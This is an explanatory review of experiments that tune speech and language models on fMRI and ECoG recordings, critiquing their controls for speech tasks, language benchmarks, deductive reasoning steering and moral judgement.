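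### From slow scans to fast recordings

If brain-tuning captures how the brain processes speech, it should also help to predict recordings from other instruments. *Fine-tuning Language Encoding Models on Slow fMRI Improves Prediction for Fast ECoG* (Vaidya, Antonello and Huth, 2026) tested this with electrocorticography (ECoG), which uses electrodes on the surface of the brain. Nine surgical patients, with 1,268 electrodes between them, had listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers tuned WavLM on the fMRI of three other people, froze it, and fitted a linear readout for each electrode. They predicted the strength of electrical activity between 70 and 200 cycles per second, which reflects the firing of nearby neurons. They sampled this strength 20 times a second, 40 times as often as the fMRI.

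The tuned models predicted ECoG better in every region examined, with the largest improvement in auditory cortex. The improvements were small. The power of the prediction error fell by 1.16% for changes slower than 0.25 Hz, the fastest that fMRI at one image every two seconds can represent, and by 0.60% for faster changes. The p-value across all electrodes was below 10⁻⁸⁷, but a p-value does not measure the size of an improvement, and electrodes in the same patient do not provide independent evidence.

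A speech model can learn about fast brain activity from slow fMRI scans because it already receives the fast sound and only has to learn which of its features matter to the brain. Suppose a brain region responds whenever a syllable begins. A two-second stretch with ten syllables will then produce a larger fMRI response than one with four. Brain-tuning can strengthen the model's feature for syllable onsets from these totals alone. The feature still changes with every syllable, so it can help predict the fast activity recorded by an electrode.

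In a further test consistent with this account, Vaidya and colleagues reduced the fMRI to one image every four seconds and tuned new models on it. The new models predicted ECoG as well as the first ones. Most of the usable fMRI signal lay between 0.01 and 0.1 cycles per second, so the discarded part was mostly noise.

More fMRI data also helped, though each doubling of the number of stories brought only about the same improvement as the one before. More stories improved the results for 176 of the 219 electrodes that responded clearly to speech.

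As with ReAlnet, the improvement transferred to other people and another instrument, so artefacts of the original recordings are unlikely to explain it. But Vaidya and colleagues did not train a version on text or on phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, though they suggest trying both. A text model had provided most of the improvement for fMRI, and it might do the same for ECoG.

### Ordinary speech tasks

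Moussa and colleagues tested their tuned models on six tasks:

- transcribing speech
- detecting which of 39 phonemes occur in a clip
- telling apart three types of sentence in TIMIT, a standard speech collection
- recognising which of 35 command words someone said
- choosing which of 46 actions a spoken request calls for, such as setting an alarm
- recognising one of six emotions

For transcription, they trained the whole of Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT further. For the other tasks they froze each model, trained a simple linear classifier on every layer and averaged the scores. Brain-tuning helped on every task except emotion, where one model improved slightly and two got slightly worse. The largest gains were in detecting phonemes and telling sentence types apart.

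The controls trained the models on the same stories with different targets. The results for Wav2Vec2.0, including those from the later study with three listeners, were:

| Training target | Match to language regions, compared with the untuned model | Speech tasks, compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching fMRI | Higher | Better on all but emotion |
| fMRI from the wrong part of the stories | Lower | Generally worse |
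| Activity of Whisper Medium, a larger speech model | Lower | Equal or slightly better |
| The story audio alone, with the original training method | No change | No change |
| Activity of Llama 2, given the transcripts | Higher, but below brain-tuning | Better on phonemes and sentence types, where it slightly beat brain-tuning |

The gains from fMRI required the right recordings and did not come from training on more speech. But a version trained on Llama 2 did slightly better than the brain-tuned models on the two tasks where brain-tuning had helped most. In the study with three listeners, which tested only those two tasks, brain-tuned models matched the Llama 2 version only after training on most of the available scans.

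The comparison used equal amounts of speech but different amounts of computation. In the later study, training on Llama 2 took about 250 passes through the stories, while brain-tuning took at most 30. On the other tasks, fMRI gave smaller gains, but the text targets brought no comparable improvement. This favours fMRI, although a different text model or choice of layers might have changed the result.

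Moussa and colleagues interpret the gains as better understanding of meaning, partly because text models help with the same tasks, but neither task obviously requires meaning. One of the sentence types in TIMIT consists of just two sentences, which every speaker reads, so a model can identify that type by recognising them. A text model's activity also indicates which words are being spoken, and the words largely determine the phonemes. A speech model could learn that connection without understanding what the words mean.

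Moussa and colleagues also ran a more direct test, comparing how close a word such as "divine" is to the similar-sounding "divide" and to the related "god" in the model's representation. Speech models generally place words that sound alike closer together than words related in meaning. Brain-tuning weakened this tendency in the late layers of Wav2Vec2.0 and HuBERT. Vattikonda and colleagues tested how well a linear readout could predict standard numerical descriptions of word meaning from the model's activity. Brain-tuning improved these predictions a lot, but by the output layer, training on LLaMA had improved them just as much.

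Brain-tuning most improves the late layers, which in untuned models are poor at detecting phonemes and telling sentence types apart. A developer would use the best layer of the untuned model, so the practical gain could be smaller than the average gain across layers. In the layer-by-layer results, recognition of command words barely changed.

### Comparison with stronger speech systems

The untuned starting model is also a weak baseline for a speech system. Moussa and colleagues compared their brain-tuned HuBERT, which has 90 million parameters, with HuBERT Large, which has 320 million and was not brain-tuned. The tuned model came close to the larger one on the speech tasks and in how well it matched the late language regions. That is impressive for 6.4 hours of scans, but a developer who wants better performance can just use the larger model. The gains from brain-tuning also shrank as the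 models grew, with the amount of fMRI data held fixed.

Whisper's untuned encoder often scored close to chance. Whisper had learned to transcribe speech from 680,000 hours of recordings, so its encoder's output almost certainly contains information about words and phonemes. Probably, averaging that output and applying a linear classifier failed to extract the information, and brain-tuning made it easier to extract. The complete Whisper system has a decoder to extract it, so a large gain for the encoder doesn't mean that brain-tuning would improve the transcripts.

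The multimodal models that Ying and colleagues adapted are roughly 50 to 1,000 times larger than the tuned HuBERT. LoRA made them better at predicting brain activity, but this doesn't show they became better at speech. If the trend in the smaller models continues, a few hours of fMRI would add little to their performance on speech tasks. Text would also be far cheaper training data, since developers can obtain transcripts for many thousands of hours of speech without scanning anyone.

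## Language models pushed towards and away from brain activity

A text model has already learned from far more text than the speech studies substituted for fMRI, so it is harder for brain recordings to add anything to it. Researchers have tested what the recordings contribute by training text models to predict brain activity better and, more recently, to predict it worse.

### From BERT to bilingual readers

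The first of these experiments was the 2019 work with BERT and a chapter of *Harry Potter*. Schwartz and colleagues scored each model by how often its prediction for 20 brain images was closer to the real responses than to those from 20 other moments, so guessing would score 50%. BERT tuned on one reader also predicted other readers' brain responses better than ordinary BERT did, with only a new output layer fitted to each reader. Tuning on MEG before fMRI helped slightly for some readers, mostly in language regions, but made no difference or made predictions worse for others.

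Scores on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests, barely changed. The largest gain was on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The version first tuned on MEG scored 65.4%, compared with 61.0% for ordinary BERT. RTE's development set has only 277 sentence pairs, so this is a difference of about 12 pairs. Scores for judging sentence similarity fell by up to 1.1 points. Schwartz and colleagues did not train a version on mismatched recordings, so it is unclear whether the small gains came from the brain data.

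Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) used fMRI from bilingual people in *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, cite that work as evidence that brain data can improve a text model on ordinary tasks. In their own experiment, however, they mainly made models worse at predicting brain activity and looked at what else the models lost.

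### Training a model to lose information about the brain

Merlin and Toneva used BERT, the small version of GPT-2, and Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They wanted to remove whatever in a model's activity predicts fMRI while keeping its ability to predict words. Simply rewarding bad predictions would not work, because the output layer could produce nonsense while the model kept all the information. They used gradient reversal, which works as follows:

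1. The model reads the words that a person saw during five brain images, or about ten seconds, and produces its internal activity.
2. One output layer uses this activity to predict words, and another uses it to predict the responses of voxels in language regions.
3. Training adjusts the brain output layer so that its predictions improve.
4. Before the same correction reaches the model itself, a reversal step multiplies it by −1. The model's weights therefore change in the direction that makes the brain predictions worse.
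5. The correction from the word predictions reaches the model unchanged.

The brain output layer keeps searching for information about the fMRI, and the model keeps losing whatever that layer finds. The loss has two parts:

L = 0.1 · L_words + 10 · L_brain

L_words is the usual penalty for poor word prediction. L_brain is the average squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses, multiplied by −1. The output layer is trained to lower L_brain, while the reversal pushes the model to raise it. The two weighted terms can be similar in size, even though the weights are 0.1 for L_words and 10 for L_brain. If L_words is 3 and the correlations are about 0.1, the word term is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and the size of the brain term is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1.

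Squaring the correlation keeps the model from satisfying the reversed objective by making predictions that run exactly opposite to the recordings. A new output layer could recover all the information from such predictions by flipping a sign. A squared correlation is lowest at zero, where a linear readout can recover nothing. Merlin and Toneva also checked the result by fitting a new readout to the model's last layer and testing it on part of the text that they had left out of training.

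Reversal could damage a model regardless of what information it removes, so they trained a control in the same way but with the fMRI images in a random order. They call the control "brain-preserving", although nothing in its training rewards a match with the brain. The shuffled images have no consistent link to the text for the brain output layer to learn, so reversal has little brain-related information to remove.

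The fMRI data came from two public datasets. In one, eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time, with 1,211 images per person. In the other, six people read 11 stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, with 4,028 images per person. Merlin and Toneva divided each text into four sections and trained a separate model for each person and held-out section. Like Vattikonda and colleagues, they adjusted the models with LoRA.

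### Effects on language tests

A comparison counted only if the reversed model predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control did and the two did not differ significantly in predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the models trained on scans from six of the eight readers met both conditions, so Merlin and Toneva compared language ability only for those models.

They measured language ability with Holmes, a benchmark of more than 200 test sets. For each set, a classifier is trained to predict a linguistic property from the model's activity, such as whether "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is grammatical. They ran every classifier six times with different random seeds and counted a win only if a model's scores were significantly higher. A control that beat the reversed model in three of the four versions trained for a person got a win score of 0.75 on that test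 set.

Averaged over all models and datasets, the control had a significantly higher win rate than the reversed model. Merlin and Toneva plot the win rates without printing their values, but they give the significance of most comparisons:

| Model and text | Readers with a significantly worse brain match after reversal | Was the control better on language tests? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | Yes, p < 0.001 |
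| BERT, *Moth* stories | 6 of 6 | Yes, p < 0.01 |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | Not quite significant, p = 0.055 |
| GPT-2, *Moth* stories | 3 of 6 | No consistent difference |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | Yes, p < 0.001 |
| Llama, *Moth* stories | Unclear: the paper gives 8, but there were 6 readers | Yes, p < 0.001 |

The counts in the middle column refer only to the brain match. Merlin and Toneva attribute the inconsistent GPT-2 result on the *Moth* stories to the reversal's weaker effect there.

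BERT trained on *Harry Potter* did worse in all five areas of the benchmark: sentence structure, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. In the other significant comparisons, the harm was clearest in sentence structure and in either meaning or word forms. No single area showed a significant difference when results were averaged over all models and datasets. A win rate doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a model could lose many test sets by small margins.

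### Whether the brain adds anything

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. Their results support a weaker claim, that in these models the information that predicts fMRI overlaps with the information needed for language tests. This overlap would exist even if the brain recordings contained no useful information that the model lacked.

Suppose a language region responds more strongly to plural subjects than to singular ones, and BERT's activity also differs between the two. The brain output layer will use this difference, so reversal will weaken it in BERT. The model will then do worse on tests of subject-verb agreement. But BERT had learned about plurals from text, and the fMRI data only determined that this information would be removed.

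Pushing the model away from any other signal that depends strongly on the words, such as the activity of another text model, would probably do similar harm. The control doesn't test this because the reordered fMRI images have no relation to the words. The shuffled control in Safarani and colleagues' monkey experiment had the same weakness.

A better control would use reversal to remove a signal that comes from another text model and is as easy to predict as the fMRI. If removing the brain signal did more harm, the brain would seem to emphasise information that is especially useful for language. Researchers could also subtract from the fMRI everything that word meanings and sentence length predict, then repeat the experiment with the remainder.

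The results could also reflect general damage to the reversed model. Training on real recordings changes a model in a consistent direction, while the changes from reordered recordings should partly cancel out, so the reversed model may have moved further from the original than the control did. The word prediction check partly addresses this concern, but it used only held-out text from the same chapter or stories. A model could lose abilities that Holmes tests on other sentences and still predict words in *Harry Potter* well.

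That check is also a problem for the claim of necessity. The reversed models predicted words about as well as the controls did, even though their last layer contained less linearly readable information about the brain. Whatever the reversal removed was therefore not essential for predicting words in these texts.

Other work also points to overlapping information. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reversed the order of the intervention. It damaged six language models by setting small groups of parameters to zero, then measured how well they predicted fMRI recordings from 112 people listening to a story in English, Chinese or French. Zeroing a small set of parameters that mattered across languages reduced the correlation with brain activity by 60%. AlKhamissi (2025) followed a family of models through training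 and found that brain alignment levelled off early and tracked formal competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of language. Both results fit a simple explanation, that a model that represents language well also predicts language regions well, and damage to one ability usually damages the other.

### Training towards the brain

Merlin and Toneva also trained a brain-tuned version of each model. These versions had the same two output layers but no reversal, and their brain loss rewarded ordinary correlation. They beat the control on language tests for all three models and both datasets (p < 0.001 in each case). This result is useful because an overlap in information explains why removal does harm but does not by itself predict that tuning will help.

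But the control had gone through reversal training, which may have made it worse than the original model. The tuned model had received correctly matched fMRI, but it had also avoided the reversal. Comparing it with the original model removes the effect of the reversal, but the tuned model had also practised predicting words in the stories, which the original had not.

| Model and text | Readers with a significantly better brain match than the control | Tuned model compared with the original on language tests |
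|---|---|---|
| BERT, *Harry Potter* | 6 of 8 | No significant difference reported |
| BERT, *Moth* stories | 5 of 6 | Better, p < 0.05 |
| GPT-2, *Harry Potter* | 2 of 8 | Significantly better only on discourse |
| GPT-2, *Moth* stories | 6 of 6 | Better, p < 0.001 |
| Llama, *Harry Potter* | 7 of 8 | Better, p < 0.001 |
| Llama, *Moth* stories | 3 of 6 | Better, p < 0.01 |

GPT-2 trained on *Harry Potter* is the most revealing case. Tuning significantly improved the brain match for only two readers. The tuned model clearly beat the control on language tests but had little advantage over the original GPT-2, so much of its lead over the control may have come from damage to the control.

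These experiments lack a comparison with a model tuned towards reordered fMRI, without reversal and with the same practice on the text. A model tuned towards the activity of a different text model would also be a useful comparison, since text targets produced much of the benefit in the speech experiments. Without these comparisons, the results for Llama and for the *Moth* stories are promising evidence that fMRI can help a text model, but they don't show that the help came from the brain.

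Brain recordings may be more useful for abilities that depend on regions outside the language network. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) examines this for deductive reasoning.

### Sentence length, word position and other simple features

The value of a brain loss also depends on which aspects of brain activity a language model predicts. In an influential 2021 comparison of 43 models, Schrimpf and colleagues found that GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2, accounted for all the explainable variance in one dataset. They took this as a sign that the brain, like GPT-2, may be optimised to predict the next word. But untrained models with random weights also predicted brain activity well.

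*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the same three datasets. In the main one, people read passages of three or four sentences while a scanner took one fMRI image per sentence. Earlier studies had split the sentences randomly into training and test sets, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as several training sentences. Slow changes in the signal could therefore inflate the scores, as in the EEG experiment with pictures shown in blocks.

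To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built features that contained no words. Each passage had its own pattern of numbers, and neighbouring sentences within it had similar numbers. With random splits, these features predicted the fMRI data better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in another. When the researchers kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers nearly reversed, and the middle layers went from worst to best.

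Sentence length and position accounted for 98% to 100% of what the untrained GPT-2 predicted. The researchers represented each sentence by adding up the model's activity over all the words in it. In an untrained GPT-2, the average activity per word is slightly positive, so longer sentences produce larger sums. The model also adds a fixed pattern for each position in the text, so the sum depends on where the sentence came in the passage.

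For the trained GPT2-XL, Feghhi and colleagues added more complex features step by step and measured how much of the model's explained variance they covered:

| Features | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding word meanings, regardless of context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding the sense each word has in its sentence | 86.2% | 92.5% |
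| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the variance in held-out brain responses, before any correction for noise. In a second dataset, recorded with electrodes while people read eight-word sentences, word position alone accounted for 81.6% of what GPT2-XL explained. In the third dataset, where people listened to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance once the researchers kept whole stories together.

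A larger reanalysis in 2026, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues), found that position and word rate together predicted brain activity about as well as GPT2-XL in two of the three datasets. It also found no robust link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity, which removes the main support for the 2021 interpretation. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using different tests, none of which the language models passed once controls had explained the apparent matches.

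Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse datasets with many hours of recordings per person, where complex features may have a much larger advantage over simple ones. Hadidi and colleagues say that many studies avoid these pitfalls. Their preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed the theoretically interesting connections in the three datasets largely to fragile methods and confounds, while the published version makes the weaker claim that some apparent alignment arose this way. A signal that follows word position isn't necessarily an artefact, since in the electrode data it probably reflects how a reader builds up the meaning of a sentence.

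*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) defends the link with language more directly. The correlations between models and fMRI remained when the number of model dimensions was reduced and when the similarity measure was changed, and they were specific to models trained on human language. Removing position information significantly lowered the scores of every class of model. Several models still scored above average without it, but the paper suggests that they had inferred position from the text, so their scores are weak evidence for anything beyond position. In an earlier paper, *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022), Merlin and Toneva had also argued that information about individual words does not fully explain the match between models and brains.

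The criticism applies only partly to the brain-tuning experiments with text models. Schwartz et al. and Merlin and Toneva both held out whole sections of text, which avoids the worst problem with random splits. Word rate cannot explain the results with *Harry Potter*, because every word stayed on the screen for half a second.

The results may still partly reflect word meanings and sentence length. Holmes includes tests of sentence length and of which words a sentence contains, so a brain loss that mainly removed these simple features would directly lower some scores. If the match with fMRI comes mostly from word meanings, brain-tuning a text model mostly rewards it for what it already learned from text.

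### A decoder that did not need the scans

A system with a strong text model can also seem to work without using the brain data. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) gave fMRI data to a language model and had it identify the words a person was hearing. They left Llama-3.2-1B unchanged and trained additional layers to compress the fMRI data and feed it into the model. Llama also received some of the preceding words, but the researchers hid half of these during training to force the system to rely on the scans.

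In one test, a system that gave Llama fMRI data and the preceding words had to pick the correct next word from 100 candidates. It was right 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing, but Llama was predicting the word from the preceding ones, as it would for any text. In a blind control, the researchers replaced all the fMRI values with zeros and left everything else the same, and accuracy stayed at about 43%. When they kept the fMRI data and removed the preceding words, accuracy fell to about zero.

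This test should have used the same system without the scans as its baseline instead of chance, because a language model can beat chance without any brain data. A control with fMRI from another moment would also be useful, since a row of zeros in place of the scan is unlike anything the system saw in training.

The fMRI data may still have contained usable information. The researchers averaged voxels in randomly chosen groups, which probably blurred the signal. The test may also have been small, since 42.86% and the 54.29% reported for a correct answer among the top ten correspond to 15 and 19 out of 35. With so few trials, the researchers could have missed a small contribution from the scans.

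Suvakovic and colleagues also improved an older kind of decoder, which proposes sentences, predicts the fMRI each would produce and keeps the sentences whose predictions best match the recording. The improved decoder scored 0.149 on METEOR, a measure of how closely the decoded text matches the real words, while the Llama system scored 0.029 on a different person and story. But they reached 0.149 by choosing the better of two versions for each test story, and part of the gain came from using a stronger text model to propose the words. They call blind controls essential for any future claim of this kind but report none for this decoder.

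## Reasoning and moral judgement

Brain recordings may improve a language model's deductive reasoning more than its language, because people solving logic problems rely on frontal and parietal regions that are largely separate from the language areas. Xiao, Du and Lin trained language models on fMRI recorded during deduction and reported gains. An earlier team trained language models on fMRI recorded during moral judgement and found no gains.

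### Seventy logic problems

Xiao and colleagues used a public dataset in which people read three premises and judged whether a conclusion followed. Half the problems were syllogisms, such as "if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, then Ken is pink." The other half were chains of comparisons, such as who is slower than whom. Invented words and names kept people and models from relying on what they already knew.

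The researchers kept ten of the 17 participants. They excluded six who had missing data or scored below chance in a session, and one whose brain image caused processing problems. They also removed two self-contradictory problems, which left 70. Each problem took about 12 to 14 seconds, so each person provided roughly a quarter of an hour of recorded problem-solving.

The ten language models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and answered 71.4% to 97.1% of the problems correctly. The people averaged 86.4%.

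Before changing the models, Xiao and colleagues measured how well the models predicted activity in the reasoning regions. The score was about 76% of the noise ceiling across all problems, but only about 27% within syllogisms or comparisons alone. Most of the higher score came from distinguishing the two types, which even an untrained network can partly do from the wording. The ceilings were correlations of only 0.26 to 0.30, so the scores correspond to correlations of about 0.20 across all problems and 0.08 within a type, a weak match on individual problems.

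### How a recording becomes a steering direction

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it processes a problem, without changing its weights. It requires a direction, which specifies how much to raise or lower each unit. To find one, Xiao and colleagues first fitted a ridge regression that predicts a person's voxel responses from the activity x of one layer:

ŷ = Wx + b

They fitted it separately for each person, layer and type of problem. They then took a problem that the model had got wrong and the person had got right, and calculated how x would have to change for Wx to resemble the person's recorded response y more closely. If squared error measures the resemblance, the direction is:

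g = Wᵀ(y − Wx)

The part in brackets is the gap between the recorded and predicted responses, and Wᵀ converts it into changes in the model's units. Suppose a model has two units, each with an activity of 1. The regression predicts one voxel's response as twice the first unit's activity and another's as half the second unit's, so Wx is (2, 0.5). If the recorded response is (3, 1), the gap is (1, 0.5) and g is (2, 0.25). The gap in the first voxel is only twice as large as in the second, but the first unit changes eight times as much because the regression found a stronger link between that unit and the brain.

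Xiao and colleagues say that the direction comes from the joint structure of model and brain. The recording determines the gap, and the relation between model and brain across all the problems determines how the model's activity changes to close it. In most of their experiments, they used cosine similarity instead of squared error, and this gives a direction with similar components.

The formula leaves out the constant b. With squared error, this adds the same shift, Wᵀb, to the direction for every problem of a given type. The shift made steering more successful, both with real recordings and with random data in their place. It had little effect without the rest of the recordings' structure, but it can't reflect how a person solved any particular problem.

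### Steering during use

Xiao and colleagues steered the attention modules in a language model's middle layers, which combine information from different words. They changed the modules' activity in small steps, up to a set distance from where it started. They checked the model's answer every five steps and stopped once it was correct.

The reported success rate was 100% for six models, meaning that for every wrong answer, the recordings of at least one of the ten people led to a change that corrected it. Recordings from a single person succeeded on 52% to 86% of the problems where they could be used.

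That is less impressive than it sounds, because the only possible answers were "True" and "False". Any disturbance that flips a wrong answer makes it right. The procedure also uses the correct answer to determine when to stop, so it can't help with a problem whose answer nobody knows. When the researchers applied a similar procedure to problems that the models had answered correctly, up to 37.6% of the answers became wrong. They had expected some of this, since a person's representation of a problem may lie closer to the wrong answer than the model's does.

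A more practical version averages the successful directions for each type of problem and adds the average to the model's activity on new problems. This improved four of the six models but not the other two, possibly because those two had made too few errors to yield a reliable average. Random directions did not help any of the six models. But the average included only directions that had already produced correct answers, so it contained information from the answer key as well as from the brain. A closer control would average the successful directions obtained from random data.

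### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning makes the change permanent, so the finished model needs neither recordings nor steering. Xiao and colleagues first trained models to reproduce the activity that successful steering had produced. In their main comparison they skipped the steering and trained on the answers and the recordings together:

L = L_answer − λ · similarity(Wx, y)

L_answer is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second term applies only to problems the model got wrong, and uses only recordings from people who got them right. W stays fixed during training, so it can't learn any of the matching, as a trained output layer could.

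The brain term sometimes had very little data behind it. Llama3.3-70B, the most accurate model, got only two of the 70 problems wrong.

The researchers tested the models on thousands of new problems with different invented words and the premises in every possible order. Compared with training on the answers alone, adding the brain term raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the ten models, with individual gains of 0.5 to 6.4 points.

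The 13-point figure in the paper's abstract comes from one model on another test. Mistral-7B had to solve "if P then Q" problems, which were absent from its training. The best of five runs with the brain term scored 83.7%, and the best of five without it scored 70.5%. A comparison of best runs depends heavily on luck, so the average of 2.2 points is a better guide to the method's effect.

The benefit also seems narrow. In the paper's results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, four models scored higher with the brain term than with answers alone and six scored lower. The average difference was about 0.01 points.

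Some of the advantage may come from tuning. For two models, the researchers chose a different similarity measure because it worked slightly better. They started one model from an already brain-guided version for the same reason. For three models, they dropped the three people whose recordings had worked least well for steering. Training on answers alone offered fewer such choices.

The gains were statistically significant across five runs per model, but those runs used the same people and the same problems. A second dataset, in which people compared pairs of pictures that differed in shape or texture, gives some support. The models received written descriptions of the pictures. Steering corrected about 80% of five models' errors, and fine-tuning with the brain term again beat training on answers alone. But the researchers again selected participants, choosing ten of 20 by how well their recordings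 had worked for steering.

### What the controls support

| Used instead of fMRI from reasoning regions | Steering | Fine-tuning together with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random data | Fewer errors corrected | Better than answers alone, but worse than fMRI |
| Random directions | Fewer errors corrected, no gain on new problems | Not applicable |
| A code for the correct answer | Not reported | No better than random data |
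| fMRI from language regions | Fewer errors corrected | Not reported |

These results support the claim that the recordings contain some structure that helps the models more than noise or a bare label does. Recordings from reasoning regions helped more than those from language regions, which suggests that it matters where in the brain the signal comes from.

Training with random data also gave better results than training with answers alone. Random data could therefore have produced part of the 2.2-point gain, so the brain data must have contributed less than 2.2 points.

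The controls do not show that the models learned how people think through a problem, because random numbers lack every property of fMRI, including the way voxel signals rise and fall together. A shuffled control would have kept those properties, but Xiao and colleagues did not run one.

Without it, the signal could reflect which of two buttons participants pressed to answer, rather than their reasoning. The researchers chose voxels that were more active during the judgement than while people read the premises, which favours voxels involved in preparing a response. The regions they searched included the precentral gyrus, which contains the primary motor cortex. Since they used only correct responses, a signal that showed which button someone pressed would also show the right answer. The failure of the answer code is evidence against this explanation for fine-tuning, but a code with two values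 is much cruder than a pattern across many voxels.

Training greatly increased the kind of similarity to the brain that it rewarded, but the standard score, which includes the constant b and compares responses across all problems, rose for some models and fell for others. So whatever helped the models did not consistently make them more brain-like by the usual measure. Xiao and colleagues accept this. They see the recordings as a tool for correcting errors, and point out that people made errors too.

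A stronger language model would have been an interesting alternative teacher. Llama3.3-70B solved more of the problems than the people did, and it can produce noise-free activity for any number of new problems. Developers can also generate more problems with known answers with little effort. Xiao and colleagues partly tested this second option with Mistral-7B by adding up to 192 synthetic problems to the original 70. The brain term still helped, which suggests that it adds something beyond the labels, but they used only one random seed.

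Text alone can also shift a model towards the brain's reasoning regions. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, made "expert" versions of three language models in six fields, including reasoning and social understanding. Some experts received only an instruction to focus on their field, while others trained on text from it. On average, experts had an advantage over the others in predicting the brain regions associated with their own field. This advantage appeared in all 18 combinations of model, method and dataset, and was significant in 12. Instructions to become an expert in irrelevant subjects, such as the anatomy of zebra stripes, did not have this effect. A useful comparison would be whether a reasoning expert made from text gains as much accuracy as a model guided by scans.

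### A null result on moral judgement

*Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (Karpov, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used fMRI data from a study by other researchers, published in 2013. The participants read short scenarios about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action from 1 to 4. The scenarios included intentional and accidental violations, some involving harm and others purity.

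The team used a version of the data that reduces each brain image to one value for each of 1,024 regions. They trained four language models with 108 to 864 million parameters to predict these values, to answer everyday moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, or both. They tried several ways of using the brain images from each scenario, such as averaging all of them or taking one near the end, and carried out 450 training runs.

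The table shows average accuracy on the ordinary ETHICS test, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Model | Trained on ETHICS and fMRI | Trained on ETHICS alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 57.0% (35 runs) | 58.3% (7 runs) |
| BERT-large | 62.0% (28 runs) | 59.2% (16 runs) |
| RoBERTa-large | 80.6% (4 runs) | 79.0% (18 runs) |
| DeBERTa-v2-xlarge | 52.9% (9 runs) | 64.1% (3 runs) |

The fMRI data brought no consistent benefit, but the runs varied so much that a benefit would have been hard to detect. RoBERTa trained on ETHICS alone had an interval from 49.7% to 91.6%, so some runs learned the task well and others hardly at all. A gain of 2.2 points, like the average in the reasoning experiment, would have been too small to distinguish from this variation.

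The brain scores, which measure how well each model's activity predicted fMRI held out from training, are more informative. After Karpov and colleagues trained the models on both fMRI and ETHICS, the average correlation went from 0.217 to 0.213 for BERT-large, from 0.173 to 0.156 for RoBERTa and from 0.271 to 0.273 for DeBERTa. None of the training methods they tried raised it significantly. The regions associated with morality and with understanding other minds did no better than the visual regions, which they had included as a control because they expected no improvement there.

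Training had therefore failed to make the models more like the participants' brains, so the experiment could not test whether a more brain-like model judges moral questions better. BERT probably did not lack the capacity to learn from brain recordings, because Schwartz and colleagues had improved its predictions of fMRI in language regions by training it on recordings of people reading a single chapter of *Harry Potter*.

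Karpov and colleagues conclude that researchers need more data on moral reasoning, and the 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues also suggests that there may have been too little. That is plausible, but other explanations fit the result equally well. The brain loss covered all 1,024 regions. Most have no special role in moral judgement and could have outweighed the few that do, as the rest of the cortex outweighed auditory cortex in the speech experiments. Reducing the image to 1,024 values may also have blurred the patterns that distinguish one moral judgement from another.

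In the reasoning experiment, Xiao and colleagues used much larger models, selected voxels that responded to the task, and applied the brain term only where it might correct an error. These choices could explain why the results differed, so the comparison is not good evidence that logic transfers from brains but morality doesn't. Nobody appears to have published a test of the same method on moral scenarios, and later attempts of any kind to train language models on fMRI of moral judgement are hard to find.

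Suitable recordings are also scarce. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) surveyed 21 datasets with many hours of brain imaging per person. These mostly cover vision and language, which AI systems already handle well. Many neuroscientists study social reasoning and self-monitoring, but usually in short experiments designed to test one hypothesis.

### Whose judgements a brain loss would copy

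More data would not solve a harder problem, which is deciding whose moral judgements to use. A syllogism has a correct answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so Xiao and colleagues could ignore the recordings of people who got a problem wrong. Average accuracy was 86.4%, so using everyone's recordings would have included about one wrong judgement in seven. Moral scenarios have no such answer. Researchers could keep only the recordings of people who judged well, but they would first have to decide which judgements were good, and they could then train the model on those judgements directly, without a scanner.

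A brain recording of someone making a judgement may contain reactions that the person would reject on reflection. Suppose volunteers respond more strongly to harm when the victim comes from their own country. A brain loss would train the model to reproduce that difference. If researchers asked the same volunteers whether nationality should matter, many might say no, because the question gives them a chance to correct their first reaction.

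Mineault and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the roadmap, citing people's preference for those close to them in family, politics, gender or race, and the shortcuts in judgement that make people easy to manipulate. Choosing an exemplary person to copy would not solve it. They consider Gandhi and note that this raises difficult questions about identity and values. Even a faithful copy might behave differently in different circumstances, as identical twins do.

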